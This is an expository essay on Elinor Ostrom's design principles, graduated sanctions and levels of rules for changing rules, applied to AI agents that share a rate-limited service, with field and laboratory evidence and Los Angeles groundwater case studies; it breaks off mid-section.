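# Ostrom's graduated sanctions and rules for changing rules, applied to populations of AI agents

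## What did Ostrom's rules say, and what would they govern among AI agents?

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how groups manage shared resources, such as fishing grounds, pastures, forests and irrigation canals. She shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for this work. She found that communities that had managed such resources for generations tended to punish a rule-breaker lightly at first and more heavily later, and that the people who lived under a rule usually had some part in changing it.

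Researchers have since tried to apply both arrangements to AI agents, programs that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Agents belonging to different companies can share a database or computing capacity. Someone then has to set limits on use, respond when an agent exceeds them, and adjust them when they are too tight or too loose.

### Shared resources and overuse

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) defined a common-pool resource as a natural or man-made system so large that excluding potential users is costly, though not impossible. She distinguished the system, such as a canal, from the units people take from it, such as cubic metres of water. Many farmers can use one canal, but the water on one farmer's field can't also be on a neighbour's. A weather forecast is different because consulting it doesn't leave less for others. Her examples of common-pool resources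 include bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers, where the unit is processing time.

In 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin described the best-known version of the problem of overuse, using the example of a pasture open to all. A herder who adds one more animal keeps the whole gain and bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass. Every herder has the same incentive, so the herds grow until they ruin the pasture. Hardin thought the users could not solve this problem without outside intervention. Other writers recommended either government control or division into private property.

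Theory gave little reason to expect users to solve the problem themselves. Rules for sharing a pasture benefit all its users, including those who did nothing to create the rules, so each user has a reason to leave the work to others. Enforcement has the same problem, since whoever confronts an offender bears the burden while everyone benefits. Ostrom called these second- and third-level dilemmas in a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009). On the conventional view, people who cannot solve the original problem should not be able to solve these either.

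*Governing the Commons* describes communities that successfully managed shared resources by making and policing their own rules. They shared mountain meadows and forests in Switzerland and Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest of their institutions was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. Ostrom compared them with failures, including fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka. She concluded that users can sometimes govern a shared resource over very long periods through institutions that resemble neither a state nor a market.

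### Eight design principles

Ostrom first looked for particular rules that the lasting cases had in common, but found none. In the Japanese villages, the right to use the commons belonged to households; in the Swiss village, it belonged to individual male citizens who owned land there; in eastern Spain, a farmer's right to water came with the parcel of land. Her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, published in 2010, reports that the case studies she and her colleagues coded contained 27 different rules about who could become a user and 112 about what a user could take or do.

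So she moved up a level and asked which general features recurred in the systems that lasted and were missing from those that failed. She arrived at eight, which she called design principles:

1. **Clear boundaries.** People know what the resource is and who may use it.
2. **Fit.** The rules on taking suit local conditions and match what each user has to contribute.
3. **Collective choice.** Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
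4. **Monitoring.** Those who check on the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to the users.
5. **Graduated sanctions.** Penalties for breaking a rule vary with the offence, and start low.
6. **Conflict resolution.** Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. **Recognition.** Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. **Nesting.** In larger systems, small units of governance sit inside bigger ones.

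Ostrom's fifth principle has been worded in two ways, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to program it. In 1990 she wrote that offenders were likely to face graduated sanctions "depending on the seriousness and context of the offense", imposed by other users, by officials accountable to the users, or by both. These sanctions ranged from insignificant fines to banishment. Her Nobel lecture adopts a revised list by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás, in which sanctions "start very low but become stronger if a user repeatedly violates a rule". Under the 1990 wording, one enormous theft of water could bring a heavy penalty straight away, while the later wording makes the penalty depend on the offender's record. Villagers can combine the two by judgement, but a software designer has to specify how much each counts, and the record is only useful if the offender can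 be recognised as the same party next time.

The third principle requires that most of those affected by the day-to-day rules can participate in modifying them. It does not require that everybody has a vote, or that any one participant can block a change. The phrase "those affected" is harder to apply to AI agents than to an irrigation village, where the people bound by a water rule and the people who suffer from a bad one are largely the same farmers. Ostrom limited her analysis to resources whose users do not significantly affect the environment of people living outside the resource's range. Agents that act on somebody else's behalf may well fall outside that limit.

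Each of these principles depends on another. Penalties that rise with repeated violations require someone to keep count, and under Ostrom's fourth principle these monitors answer to the users, who in the lasting systems could dismiss a guard for slacking. The right to change rules depends on outside recognition. If a government doesn't recognise local rules, members who lose a vote can appeal to the government. Ostrom observed in her chapter for Ingram and Hong that groups in this position have had to rely almost entirely on unanimity, which makes any change slow and laborious.

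In 1990 Ostrom called her list of design principles "still quite speculative" and declined to say that they were necessary for an institution to last. Later case studies have mostly supported the list, but she continued to warn against using it as a blueprint. She had derived the principles afterwards from systems that irrigators and fishers built without those principles in mind. In a footnote to her Nobel lecture, she conceded that the term "design principle" had confused many readers and that "best practices" might have been a better term.

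In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, Ostrom suggested turning each principle into a question and starting the search for a solution there. For the fifth principle, the question is roughly whether penalties can be adjusted so that someone who makes a mistake or commits a small infraction gets enough of a warning to comply in future. This seems the right way to use the list when the users are programs, because designers can start with features that recur in old institutions, but those features don't guarantee that a new institution will last.

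### Rules about rules

Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules, which separate a rule from the procedure for changing it. We need that separation to say who may change a rule.

Operational rules govern daily conduct. They set when, where and how a person may take units from the resource, who monitors this, and what the penalty is for each violation. Collective-choice rules govern how people make and change the operational rules. Constitutional rules determine who may take part in that process and how people make the collective-choice rules. On an irrigation canal, an operational rule might give each farmer a two-hour turn at the water. A collective-choice rule might let the farmers' council change the length of a turn by majority vote. A constitutional rule might set the size of the council and who may sit on it.

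People change the rules at one level within the rules of the level beneath, which stay fixed for the time being. Deeper rules are usually harder to change, which Ostrom saw as an advantage because it lets people form stable expectations of one another. The levels need not be formal, and people can make a collective-choice decision in a legislature or in the local coffeehouse. Ostrom was interested in working rules, the ones people actually know about, monitor and enforce, which may differ a good deal from the written law.

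People with no authority to organise themselves are stuck in what Ostrom calls a "single-tier world". Others set the structure of their situation, and they can only choose the best strategy within it. An AI agent working under a company's limits is in the same position, unless someone creates a procedure that lets it, or someone speaking for it, propose a different limit.

The levels also distinguish two kinds of tightening. Graduated sanctions punish a repeat offender more severely but leave the operational rule unchanged. When a community cuts everyone's allowance, it changes the operational rule through collective choice. A system can be good at one of these and have no means of doing the other.

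A second tool describes what is inside a single rule. Sue Crawford and Ostrom published it in 1995: Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, broke statements about conduct into parts, much as a grammar breaks up a sentence. The usual abbreviation is ADICO, for five components:

- **Attributes**: who the statement applies to.
- **Deontic**: whether they must, may or must not do something.
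- **Aim**: the action or outcome in question.
- **Conditions**: when, where or how it applies.
- **Or else**: the penalty for not complying.

The blog post *What is an institution?* gives the example that villagers (attributes) must not (deontic) let their animals trample the irrigation channels (aim) during the harvest season (conditions), or they face a fine (or else). In the grammar, a statement with all five components is a rule. Without the fine, it is a norm. Without the "must not" as well, it is a shared strategy, which describes what people there generally do.

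In this grammar, Ostrom's graduated sanctions are a series of penalties in the "or else" position, where the village example has one fine. An amendment can alter any of the five components. It can apply the rule to new people, turn a prohibition into a permission, confine the rule to certain hours, or soften the penalties without changing the required conduct.

### Agents, operators and norms

Most of the AI agents discussed here are built on language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text, including instructions to other software. An instance is one running copy of a model. A company can run a hundred instances of one model in the morning and shut them all down by evening, so the number of agents can change much faster than the number of farmers in a village. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and is responsible for it.

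Computer scientists who work on multi-agent systems use "norm" more broadly than Crawford and Ostrom did. They mean any rule about what agents must, may or must not do, with or without a penalty, as long as agents can break it. A "staff only" sign states a norm because people can ignore it. Making the forbidden action technically impossible, as a locked door does, is called regimentation. A norm-governed multi-agent system is one whose designers have explicitly written down its norms, along with procedures for detecting and responding to violations.

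*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Ostrom's eight principles to communities of people and institutions rather than AI agents. It uses them to classify how these communities hold data, models, computing power and other AI resources in common. The paper also treats technical architecture, such as a gate on an interface, as an instrument of governance on a par with written rules, and this point applies directly to agents. A village often chooses between a fence and a fine based on the price of fencing. In software, the equivalent of a fence may take only a few lines of code, so a designer who prefers a norm that agents can break needs a reason.

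### A shared service with a limit on requests

Suppose five freight companies jointly pay for an online service that answers questions about shipping schedules. It can handle 1,000 requests a minute. Each company runs four agents that query it, twenty in all, and the companies have agreed that no agent may send more than 50 requests a minute. In the grammar's terms, every agent (attributes) must (deontic) send no more than 50 requests (aim) in any minute (conditions), or else it faces the agreed penalties.

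The service is a common-pool resource for its members. The unit is an answered request, and answering one agent's request uses capacity that is then unavailable to others. The agents withdraw these units and pass them straight to their operators, like fishers who sell their catch on the quay.

Each agent can gain by sending more requests while the others hold steady. Suppose one agent doubles its rate to 100 while the other nineteen stay at 50. The service now receives 1,050 requests, and if it drops the excess at random, it answers about 95 in every 100. The offender gets about 95 answers instead of 50, and each of the others loses between two and three. If all twenty double their rate, the service receives 2,000 requests and answers half of them, so each agent sends twice as many requests to get the same 50 answers. They would probably do worse than that, because agents tend to resend failed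 requests.

The schedule service differs from a pasture in how overuse affects it. Ostrom noted that overuse of a bridge leads to congestion, while overuse of a fishery can destroy its ability to produce fish. The schedule service is much more like the bridge because its capacity is available again the next minute. A single breach therefore does limited and temporary harm, and the companies can be lenient about it.

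The companies could also regiment the limit by having the service refuse every agent's fifty-first request. Many services do this, and it is often sensible for a plain numerical cap. But the service would then refuse an agent with an urgent job even in a minute when half the capacity was idle. Counting also can't enforce some norms. If the companies also agree that agents may mark a request "urgent" only when a shipment is truly at risk, the service can count the urgent requests but cannot tell whether the shipments are at risk. So suppose the companies make it possible for agents to exceed the limit and respond to breaches afterwards.

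If an agent limited to 50 requests a minute sends 90, a first warning might be a notice to the agent and its operator giving the limit, the number sent and the penalty for doing it again. The service would still answer as many requests as it could, and the agent's allowance would stay at 50.

Penalties increase with repeated breaches. On the third breach within a week, the service cuts the agent's allowance to 25 for a day. If the breaches continue, it suspends the agent for a week, and the heaviest penalty is to cut off all four of the operator's agents. The other companies' agents keep their allowance of 50. This assumes that the service can recognise an agent it has already warned, which is a much safer assumption about a farmer than about an instance that its operator can replace in seconds.

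A rule change starts from a different kind of evidence, such as logs showing that no more than ten agents ever run between midnight and six, so half the capacity goes unused. If one company then proposes a night limit of 100 and four of the five companies vote for it, an agent that sends 90 requests at two in the morning no longer breaks the rules. The same procedure can tighten the limit. If a sixth company joined with four agents, the daytime limit would have to fall to 41 to keep the total within capacity.

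The vote depends on constitutional rules that the companies must have settled beforehand. These rules give the votes to the companies and make four out of five enough to pass. The companies could instead have given the votes to the agents, or reserved one for the customers whose freight waits on the answers.

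## Why do graduated sanctions work among people?

The first penalty in the schedule service was a notice, which took nothing away from the offender. Some of the communities Ostrom studied started with penalties almost as light, and most of their members still kept the rules. She argues that a small first penalty mainly informs people, while the threat comes from the heavier penalties that can follow.

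### What the old communities charged

The best records come from eastern Spain. Ostrom describes irrigation communities in Valencia where farmers along a canal usually take water in a fixed order. Each farmer may take as much as his crops need, so those further down don't know exactly when their turn will come, and anyone who misses his turn must wait for the next rotation. Farmers are always tempted to take water early. For centuries, a court of canal officials has met outside the cathedral on Thursday mornings to hear accusations and decide them immediately.

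Books of fines survive from nearby Castellón, which had a similar system. They record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, in a community of roughly 1,000 households. Officials could impose large fines but charged a few pennies at most. The amount varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appear in the book only once.

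Ostrom used these books to estimate how often farmers stole water. She compared about 200 recorded thefts a year with some 25,000 occasions on which a farmer could have stolen, which gives a rate below 1 percent. The estimate is rough because it depends on a guess about the length of the rotation. But even if the guards missed three of every four thefts, farmers stole on only about 3 percent of those occasions.

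In the Swiss village of Törbel, a regulation of 1517 allowed a citizen to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed over the winter. A local official fined anyone who sent more and kept half the money. The fines were substantial, so Törbel is a better example of local enforcement than of a mild first penalty.

The clearest example of graduated penalties comes from three Japanese villages that the political scientist Margaret McKean studied. The villages closed their mountain commons for most of the year, and many hired guards to patrol on horseback. A guard could settle an occasional offence quietly by demanding some cash and sake. The offender also lost the illegal harvest and had to pay the village a fine to get his tools and horse back. Fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on how serious the offence was and how readily the offender made amends. The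 written codes also took past behaviour into account. The harshest penalty was ostracism or banishment, which the villages occasionally used.

Of these three cases, only the Japanese codes clearly made the penalty depend on the offender's record. Ostrom's histories are therefore better evidence for penalties that local people adjust to the circumstances than for a fixed schedule for first, second and third offences.

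### What a small penalty tells people

Ostrom borrowed the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who used it to explain why people pay taxes. Most taxpayers choose to pay, although the state can coerce those it catches evading. They keep paying as long as they believe that the money serves its purpose and that others are not taking advantage of them by evading.

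Ostrom thought users of a commons made the same sort of conditional commitment. A farmer follows the rules, except in dire emergencies, if most of the others do. Enforcement therefore deters people who are tempted to cheat and reassures everyone else that their restraint isn't wasted.

A fine of a few pennies can reassure people. When a guard catches a farmer taking water out of turn, the theft stops, and the farmer learns that others who try it will probably get caught too. The neighbours hear about it, and his reputation for reliability now depends on what he does next. Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, conceded that first penalties were often too low to change whether cheating was worthwhile. She thought it better to regard them as information for the offender, who learns that the others noticed but still trust him and want only a token in return.

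A heavy fine at this stage could do harm. Suppose a farmer who normally keeps the rules takes water once because his crop is about to die. Harsh punishment may leave him resentful and less willing to comply in future. The person who catches him may one day be in the same position and hope for understanding.

Communities tolerated less rule-breaking when it could do more damage. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village was breaking the rules of the commons, cutting oversized trees and sneaking in at night. Inspectors kept quiet because they sympathised and expected the trouble to pass, and the commons survived. In the village of Shiwa, during a severe drought, a single farmer who broke a dike to get water could have done terrible harm to the others, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night, watching one another, until the drought ended.

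Sanctions require monitoring, and Ostrom's communities made it easy and worthwhile. On a canal, the farmer who is next in line waits near the gate and can see whether the farmer before him takes too long. Monitors were also rewarded. In Castellón, the canal's chief officer received two-thirds of each fine and the accuser received the rest. The Japanese guards kept the sake that offenders paid, and in some villages the post was among the most prestigious a young man could hold. A less obvious reward is knowledge. A farmer who will comply only if others do needs to know whether they are complying, so even a patrol that finds no offenders is useful to him. Paying monitors out of fines gives them a reason to find offences, but small fines limited that incentive and kept the guards on tolerable terms with the farmers.

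Small fines stop reassuring people once the same person keeps breaking the rules. Ostrom saw repeated offending as a real danger to these systems and expected monitors to respond with larger penalties, with expulsion as the last resort. Expulsion was a serious threat because people had so much to lose by leaving. A farmer in Valencia could not take his land, or the water right attached to it, with him, and a Japanese household needed the village's permission even to split in two.

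### Deterrence, reputation and shame

Some of this would work on a person who cared only about gains and losses. Such a person would mind a large fine, a confiscated horse or expulsion. He would also learn from being caught if he had underestimated the guards.

Reputation also works on a calculating person, but only if other people recognise him and remember what he did, and he needs their help or business later. A farmer known for stealing water may find nobody willing to lend him a cart.

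Shame and guilt hurt people even when they lose nothing else. Ostrom defines guilt as the anguish people inflict on themselves for breaking a norm, and shame as what they feel when others know about it. A sense of fairness can support or undermine a penalty, because it makes people angry with cheats but also makes them resent a punishment out of proportion to the offence.

Laboratory games give some reason to believe that these motives matter. Typically, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. If one player in a group of ten puts in 10 units, every member might get 5 back. The group receives 50 in total, but the contributor is 5 worse off, so a selfish player puts in nothing. According to Ostrom's summary of many such experiments, people contribute 40 to 60 percent of their money in the first round. Contributions then decline, and over 70 percent of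 players give nothing in a final round announced in advance. But when the rules allow it, some players pay to punish low contributors even in that final round, which is hard to explain as an investment in deterrence because punishing can no longer improve anyone's behaviour towards them.

Ostrom concluded that groups contain several kinds of people. Conditional cooperators contribute if they expect others to, willing punishers will rebuke or fine a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off, and rational egoists consider only their own payoff. On this view, a token fine may be enough for a conditional cooperator who slipped, and the heavy penalties are mostly for the egoists.

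Who imposes the penalty also matters. In an experiment in three Colombian villages that Ostrom cites, villagers cooperated less under imperfect outside enforcement than when they could simply talk face to face. She suggested that weak outside monitoring can be the worst arrangement because it discourages people from developing their own norms and leaves the risk of being caught low enough for some to take. People may also come to regard a small fine as the price of breaking the rule.

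### What a ladder costs and whom it spares

Suppose a user cares only about gains and fines. Breaking the rule gains the user 10 per period. Monitors catch one violation in four and wrongly flag a compliant user in 2 periods out of 100.

Call the gain *g*, the chance of catching a violation *p*, the chance of a wrong flag *q* and the fine *F*. Breaking the rule brings in *g* − *pF* on average. Complying brings in −*qF*, because even an innocent user sometimes pays. So the fine deters only if

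*F* > *g* / (*p* − *q*)

With these numbers, the fine has to exceed 10 / 0.23, or about 43.5. A flat fine of 40 would exactly cancel the gain if monitors never made mistakes, but it falls slightly short because they sometimes fine compliant users. It is also hard on those users, who each pay 40 about twice in 100 periods.

With graduated fines instead of a flat one, the first detection costs 2, the second 10, and each later one 40. After ten consecutive periods without a flag, the user's record expires and the next fine is 2 again. Most wrong flags now fall on a clean record, so they cost only 2. Sometimes two or three come close together and cost more, but over the long run the compliant user pays about 9 per 100 periods instead of 80.

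A user who breaks the rule in every period gets caught every four periods on average, and gains 40 in the meantime.

| | Flat fine of 40 | Ladder of 2, 10 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant user: average fines per 100 periods | 80 | about 9 |
| Constant violator: average profit after first fine | 0 | 38 |
| After second fine | 0 | 68 |
| After third fine | 0 | 68 |

(The violator's figures leave out a chance of about 1 in 18, after each detection, that ten undetected periods clear the record.)

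Under the ladder, the violator makes money until the third detection and roughly breaks even from then on. The community never gets the 68 back. It accepts that loss to spare people who are innocent or made one mistake. It also counts on the determined offender staying until the fine reaches 40, so the ladder won't stop someone who leaves after the second detection.

A violator who knows that records expire after ten periods can also exploit the rule by stopping after the second detection, complying until his record is clean and then starting again. He could do this indefinitely and would make about 3 per period. Keeping records for twenty periods makes this less profitable, but it raises the compliant user's fines from about 9 to about 16 per 100 periods.

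Deterrence alone doesn't explain a first penalty of 2. That penalty would stop a selfish user who looks no further ahead only if getting caught also hurt him by the equivalent of about 40 more, through lost reputation, shame or both. A user who does look ahead has one more reason to hesitate, because each detection brings the fine of 40 closer.

### A counter that forgets

Harré (2025) used the prisoner's dilemma to write graduated sanctions as a formula in *From Firms to Computation*. Two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect, and their payoffs are years in jail. If both cooperate, they serve one year each, and if both defect, they serve two. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves three years. Defecting therefore shortens a player's sentence by one year, whatever the other player does.

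Harré then gives each player a counter, *k*, for past defections. A new defection adds *λk* years to the sentence, where *λ* sets the severity. The first defection carries no extra penalty because *k* is still zero. Once *λk* exceeds one year, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. If *λ* is 0.4, for example, the extra years for successive defections are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, so the fourth is the first that leaves the player worse off than cooperating. The institution in this model notices every defection, and the result follows from the payoffs chosen. The model illustrates the logic but is not evidence that people or machines behave that way.

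Harré also suggests letting the counter decay, so that an occasional lapse doesn't count against someone permanently. To see the effect when monitors make mistakes, suppose the counter loses a tenth of its value each period and every flag adds one. With the detection rates used above, the constant violator's counter averages 2.5 and the compliant user's averages 0.2. Monitors flag the violator 12.5 times as often as the compliant user, so under a flat fine he pays 12.5 times as much. Under the counter, he also pays 12.5 times as much per flag, so his total is about 156 times as large.

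I think the best purely arithmetical argument for graduating sanctions by record is that a single flag is weak evidence of cheating, and the evidence becomes strong as flags accumulate. If penalties grow with the record, most of the punishment falls on the people most likely to be guilty.

Another argument for graduated sanctions is that people differ. Iwasa and Lee (2013) state their model's conclusion in the paper's title, *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*. Differences might matter because a light penalty stops people with little to gain or a good name to lose, so the community can save heavy penalties for the rest. If everyone faced the same temptation, a single penalty just large enough to outweigh it would stop them all, and any smaller penalty would be useless.

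### Evidence from the field

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) carried out the broadest test of Ostrom's principles in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They collected 91 studies of forests, fisheries, irrigation systems, pastures and other shared resources, and coded 77 cases from the more detailed ones. For each case, they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether each principle was present. They left an entry blank if the original study was unclear.

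Thirty-six cases had data on both graduated sanctions and success. Thirteen of the 20 communities with graduated sanctions succeeded, compared with 4 of the 16 without them. If graduated sanctions and success were unrelated, a gap at least this large would appear in about 2 of every 100 samples.

The table gives the results for every principle, three of which Cox and colleagues split in two. The last column is the number of cases that fit Ostrom's theory (success with the principle, or failure without it) divided by the number that don't.

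| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent | Fitting cases per non-fitting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries: users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 5.3 |
| Clear boundaries: resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 2.2 |
| Fit: rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 5.0 |
| Fit: benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| Collective choice | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 2.8 |
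| Monitoring: monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 3.8 |
| Monitoring: monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 11.7 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 2.3 |
| Conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 3.2 |
| Recognition | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | 2.2 |
| Nesting | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 2.0 |

Every principle has at least twice as many supportive cases as unsupportive ones, but the support for graduated sanctions is among the weaker results. Support is strongest for monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users. The counts also depend on how the cases are coded. *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009), an earlier version of the review, counted 40 supportive cases for graduated sanctions and 8 unsupportive ones, while the 2010 version counted 25 and 11.

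I would be cautious about reading much into the result for graduated sanctions, mainly because a community counted as lacking them may punish every offence equally or never punish anyone. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of rising penalties from the benefit of having penalties at all. Cox and colleagues also count a penalty as graduated if it rises with either the severity or the repetition of offences, so we can't tell which of the two matters. And they had too much missing data to analyse the principles together. This matters because a community with graduated sanctions probably has monitors as well, and monitoring may explain most of its success.

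The figures also don't establish causation. The review describes a statistical study by Agrawal and Chhatre of 95 community forests in India, which found that forests with a guard were in worse condition. They interpreted this as villagers hiring guards because their forests were already in trouble. Similarly, communities could adopt sanctions because they are already in trouble, or thriving communities could find it easier to run a careful system of penalties.

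In Maharashtra, India, three communities all had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the one that strictly enforced them managed its forest well. In the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe, Frances Cleaver found people who would rather spend time negotiating a consensus about water than impose penalties. The village that seemed to manage its water best was also notable for its other joint activities and frequent social occasions. Cleaver's case suggests that a community without graduated fines may still have other ways of keeping order.

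### Evidence from the laboratory

Experimenters can change one arrangement and hold the others fixed. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) gave participants a shared resource to draw on. Some could talk to one another, either once or repeatedly. Others couldn't talk but could penalise one another repeatedly. A third set talked once and could then impose penalties. Participants aimed most of their penalties at those who overused the resource. The design separates the effects of agreement from those of punishment, but it doesn't compare rising penalties with flat ones.

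Later work suggests that talking is at least as important as punishing. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes an experiment in which researchers at Arizona State University and Indiana University, including Ostrom, had participants steer figures around a screen to harvest tokens from a shared stock. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a guard's conversation with a first offender may matter more than the small fine.

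Some experimental evidence also supports starting gently. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) studied a game in which punishing someone in one round affects how much people can contribute in later rounds. When high contributors punished too readily, their groups tended to get stuck in wasteful cycles of punishment and retaliation. Groups whose high contributors were more patient did well, even if they began uncooperatively. But the players chose how readily to punish, so the patient groups may also have differed in other ways.

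The most direct test is by van Klingeren and Buskens (2023), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*. Participants in their laboratory game shared a resource and could sanction one another. The severity of a punishment depended on the offender's history under the graduated system, but not under the strict one. The experimenters imposed the system on some groups and let others choose. Graduated sanctions did better than strict ones in the long term, and the results partly supported letting groups choose.

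Both systems included punishment, so this experiment comes much closer than the field studies to isolating the effect of graduation. But "long term" here means the later part of a game, whereas Ostrom's villages lasted for generations. Laboratory participants also normally stay until the session ends and can't return under a new identity, so the offenders were still there to receive the heavier penalties.

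## Who may change the rules in a lasting commons?

The institutions that Ostrom studied lasted for centuries, but their operational rules changed. She thought it almost impossible to get such rules right on the first try, or even after several, and conditions kept changing. Following the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, she counted an institution as stable if people changed its rules by a procedure they had settled beforehand.

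### Who votes, and who decides who votes

In Törbel, the Swiss village that limited each citizen's cows, all citizens vote on the village statutes. Under those statutes, an association of all citizens who own cattle runs the summer pasture. It meets once a year to discuss the rules and elect the officials who impose fines, so a cattle owner who objects to a fine can complain at that meeting.

The constitutional question is who counts as a citizen, and the villagers of Törbel answered it in articles they signed in 1483. A foreigner who bought land there gained no right to the common pasture or forest, and the existing holders of land and water rights still decided whether to admit him.

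*Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) describes some communities where one or a few leaders decide on rule changes alone, others that require a majority or a larger majority, and others that require near unanimity.

### Groundwater under Los Angeles

Ostrom's fullest account of people building new rules comes from the groundwater basins under Los Angeles. For it, she and fellow researchers attended the water producers' meetings, read internal memoranda and interviewed participants.

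A groundwater basin is a body of sand and gravel that holds water. Its safe yield is the amount that flows in during an average year. If people pump out more than that for long enough, the sand and gravel compact and hold less water, and near the coast seawater gets in.

California law encouraged people to pump too much groundwater. Landowners above a basin had one kind of right to the water, and cities and water companies that pumped it for use elsewhere had another. Anyone who openly took more than the surplus for five years could gain a right superior to both, but nobody knew how large the surplus was. Lawyers advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend it later.

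The first basin to stop the race was the Raymond Basin, where the city of Pasadena pumped about as much as everyone else combined. In 1937 Pasadena sued the city of Alhambra and 30 other producers. The court asked a state agency to measure the basin, which took until 1943 and cost about $53,000. The agency found that producers were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin with a safe yield of 21,900. (An acre-foot would cover an acre of land one foot deep.)

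Now everyone had the same figures. Because of the lawsuit, if they failed to agree, a judge would decide who had to cut back, whereas before they would have gone on pumping. No one could predict how the judge would rule. Ostrom illustrates the problem with round numbers. Suppose the landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet, the cities and companies pump 18,000, and the total has to fall to 22,000. A judge who put the cities and companies first would leave the landowners 4,000. A judge who put the landowners first would leave the cities and companies 10,000. If everyone cuts by the same percentage, the landowners keep 8,800 and the others 13,200, so both sides avoid their worst outcome.

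The parties agreed on equal percentage cuts within six months of starting serious talks. All but one of the 32 eventually signed, and in December 1944 the judge made the agreement binding on everyone. The company that had refused appealed and lost. The court appointed a watermaster, an official who monitors each party's pumping. The parties paid two-thirds of the cost and the state paid the rest.

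The West Basin, on the coast, had about 500 parties, and those inland were in less of a hurry to act because the seawater would reach their neighbours first. The producers formed an association, shared the results of technical surveys and published a weekly newsletter. Three producers went to court in 1945. The state's investigators recommended cutting pumping to a safe yield of 30,000 acre-feet, but by 1952 producers were pumping 90,000, and even those who favoured cuts objected to the recommendation. A committee of six lawyers and five engineers then worked out that everyone could cut by 25 to 30 percent without serious economic harm.

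The producers' interim agreement bound nobody until the holders of 80 percent of the water rights had signed and the court had approved it. A producer could therefore sign without fear of being the only one to cut back. The signatories' share reached 82.5 percent in 1954. The inland city of Hawthorne refused to join and pumped more. When a court made the final agreement binding on everyone in 1961, Hawthorne appealed, lost and cut back too.

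Producers in the neighbouring Central Basin had watched all this. They hired engineers to measure the basin and agreed on the general terms before going to court, which saved them years.

| Basin | Parties or well owners | Who accepted the final terms | Cut in pumping | Lawsuit to judgment | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond | 32 | all but one | about 25% | 1937–1944 | about $300,000 |
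| West | about 500 | holders of 82% of rights | just under 30% | 1945–1961 | $3 million |
| Central | about 750 | holders of over 75% of rights | 20% | 1962–1965 | $450,000 |

The West and Central basins still needed more water than nature supplied. Producers helped draft a state law that let residents create a district to tax pumping and use the money to refill the basins. Creating a district required signatures from 10 percent of registered voters, a stated limit on its taxes, the approval of a state department and a majority in a special election. The West Basin's producers feared that their larger neighbour would dominate a joint district, and they agreed to one only after receiving assurances about representation. Voters approved the joint district in 1959.

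Ostrom used these cases to answer the theory that nobody will do the unrewarding work of making rules. The producers could proceed in small steps, starting with inexpensive meetings and surveys, and each step made the next one cheaper or more attractive. The state provided courts, information and part of the money, but the producers worked out the limits themselves. Compliance has been high. When the Moneta Water Company repeatedly took more than its share, the watermaster described its conduct over several pages of an annual report, and the company soon complied.

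### The same tools in the Mojave Desert

San Bernardino County, to the northeast, had access to the same courts and kinds of special district. Voters there created the Mojave Water Agency in 1960, and the agency hired a lawyer who had worked on the West and Central Basin cases. In 1966 it went to court to settle water rights across the whole region at once.

The region contained fifteen groundwater basins, only some of them connected, and its residents disagreed about whether they had a common problem. In 1964 the agency called overuse of the Mojave River basins an "unquestionable fact", while a state department denied that two large basins in the area were being overused. Producers had no voluntary association in which to debate the question. The agency negotiated mainly with the largest producers, although there were far more small ones. The case was suspended in 1974, after several elections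 to recall officials. When Ostrom published her book in 1990, the region still had no limits on pumping.

Ostrom concluded that the Mojave agency was wrong to start with a large district. Around Los Angeles, people settled water rights one basin at a time and then built the larger district. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the Mojave region was also much bigger and more complicated. But it shows that courts and elections aren't enough when people disagree about the facts.

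Outside authorities can also undo a rule that users want. In the Sri Lankan fishing village of Mawelle, fishers took turns using nets half a mile long from a beach with room for two at a time. They could have made good use of only 20 to 30 nets. A 1933 law limited the number to those already in use, but officials didn't enforce it, and by 1945 there were 71. In the 1960s two local faction leaders used their connections with politicians to register 24 more. The other fishers tried to keep the new nets out by restarting the rotation before it reached them, which led to a brawl at sea. Police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns, and the total number of nets reached 108.

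### When users support a change

Ostrom wrote the decision facing each user as a comparison. Call the benefit a user expects under the new rules *B*ₙ and the benefit under the old ones *B*ₒ. The user's incentive to change is

*D* = *B*ₙ − *B*ₒ

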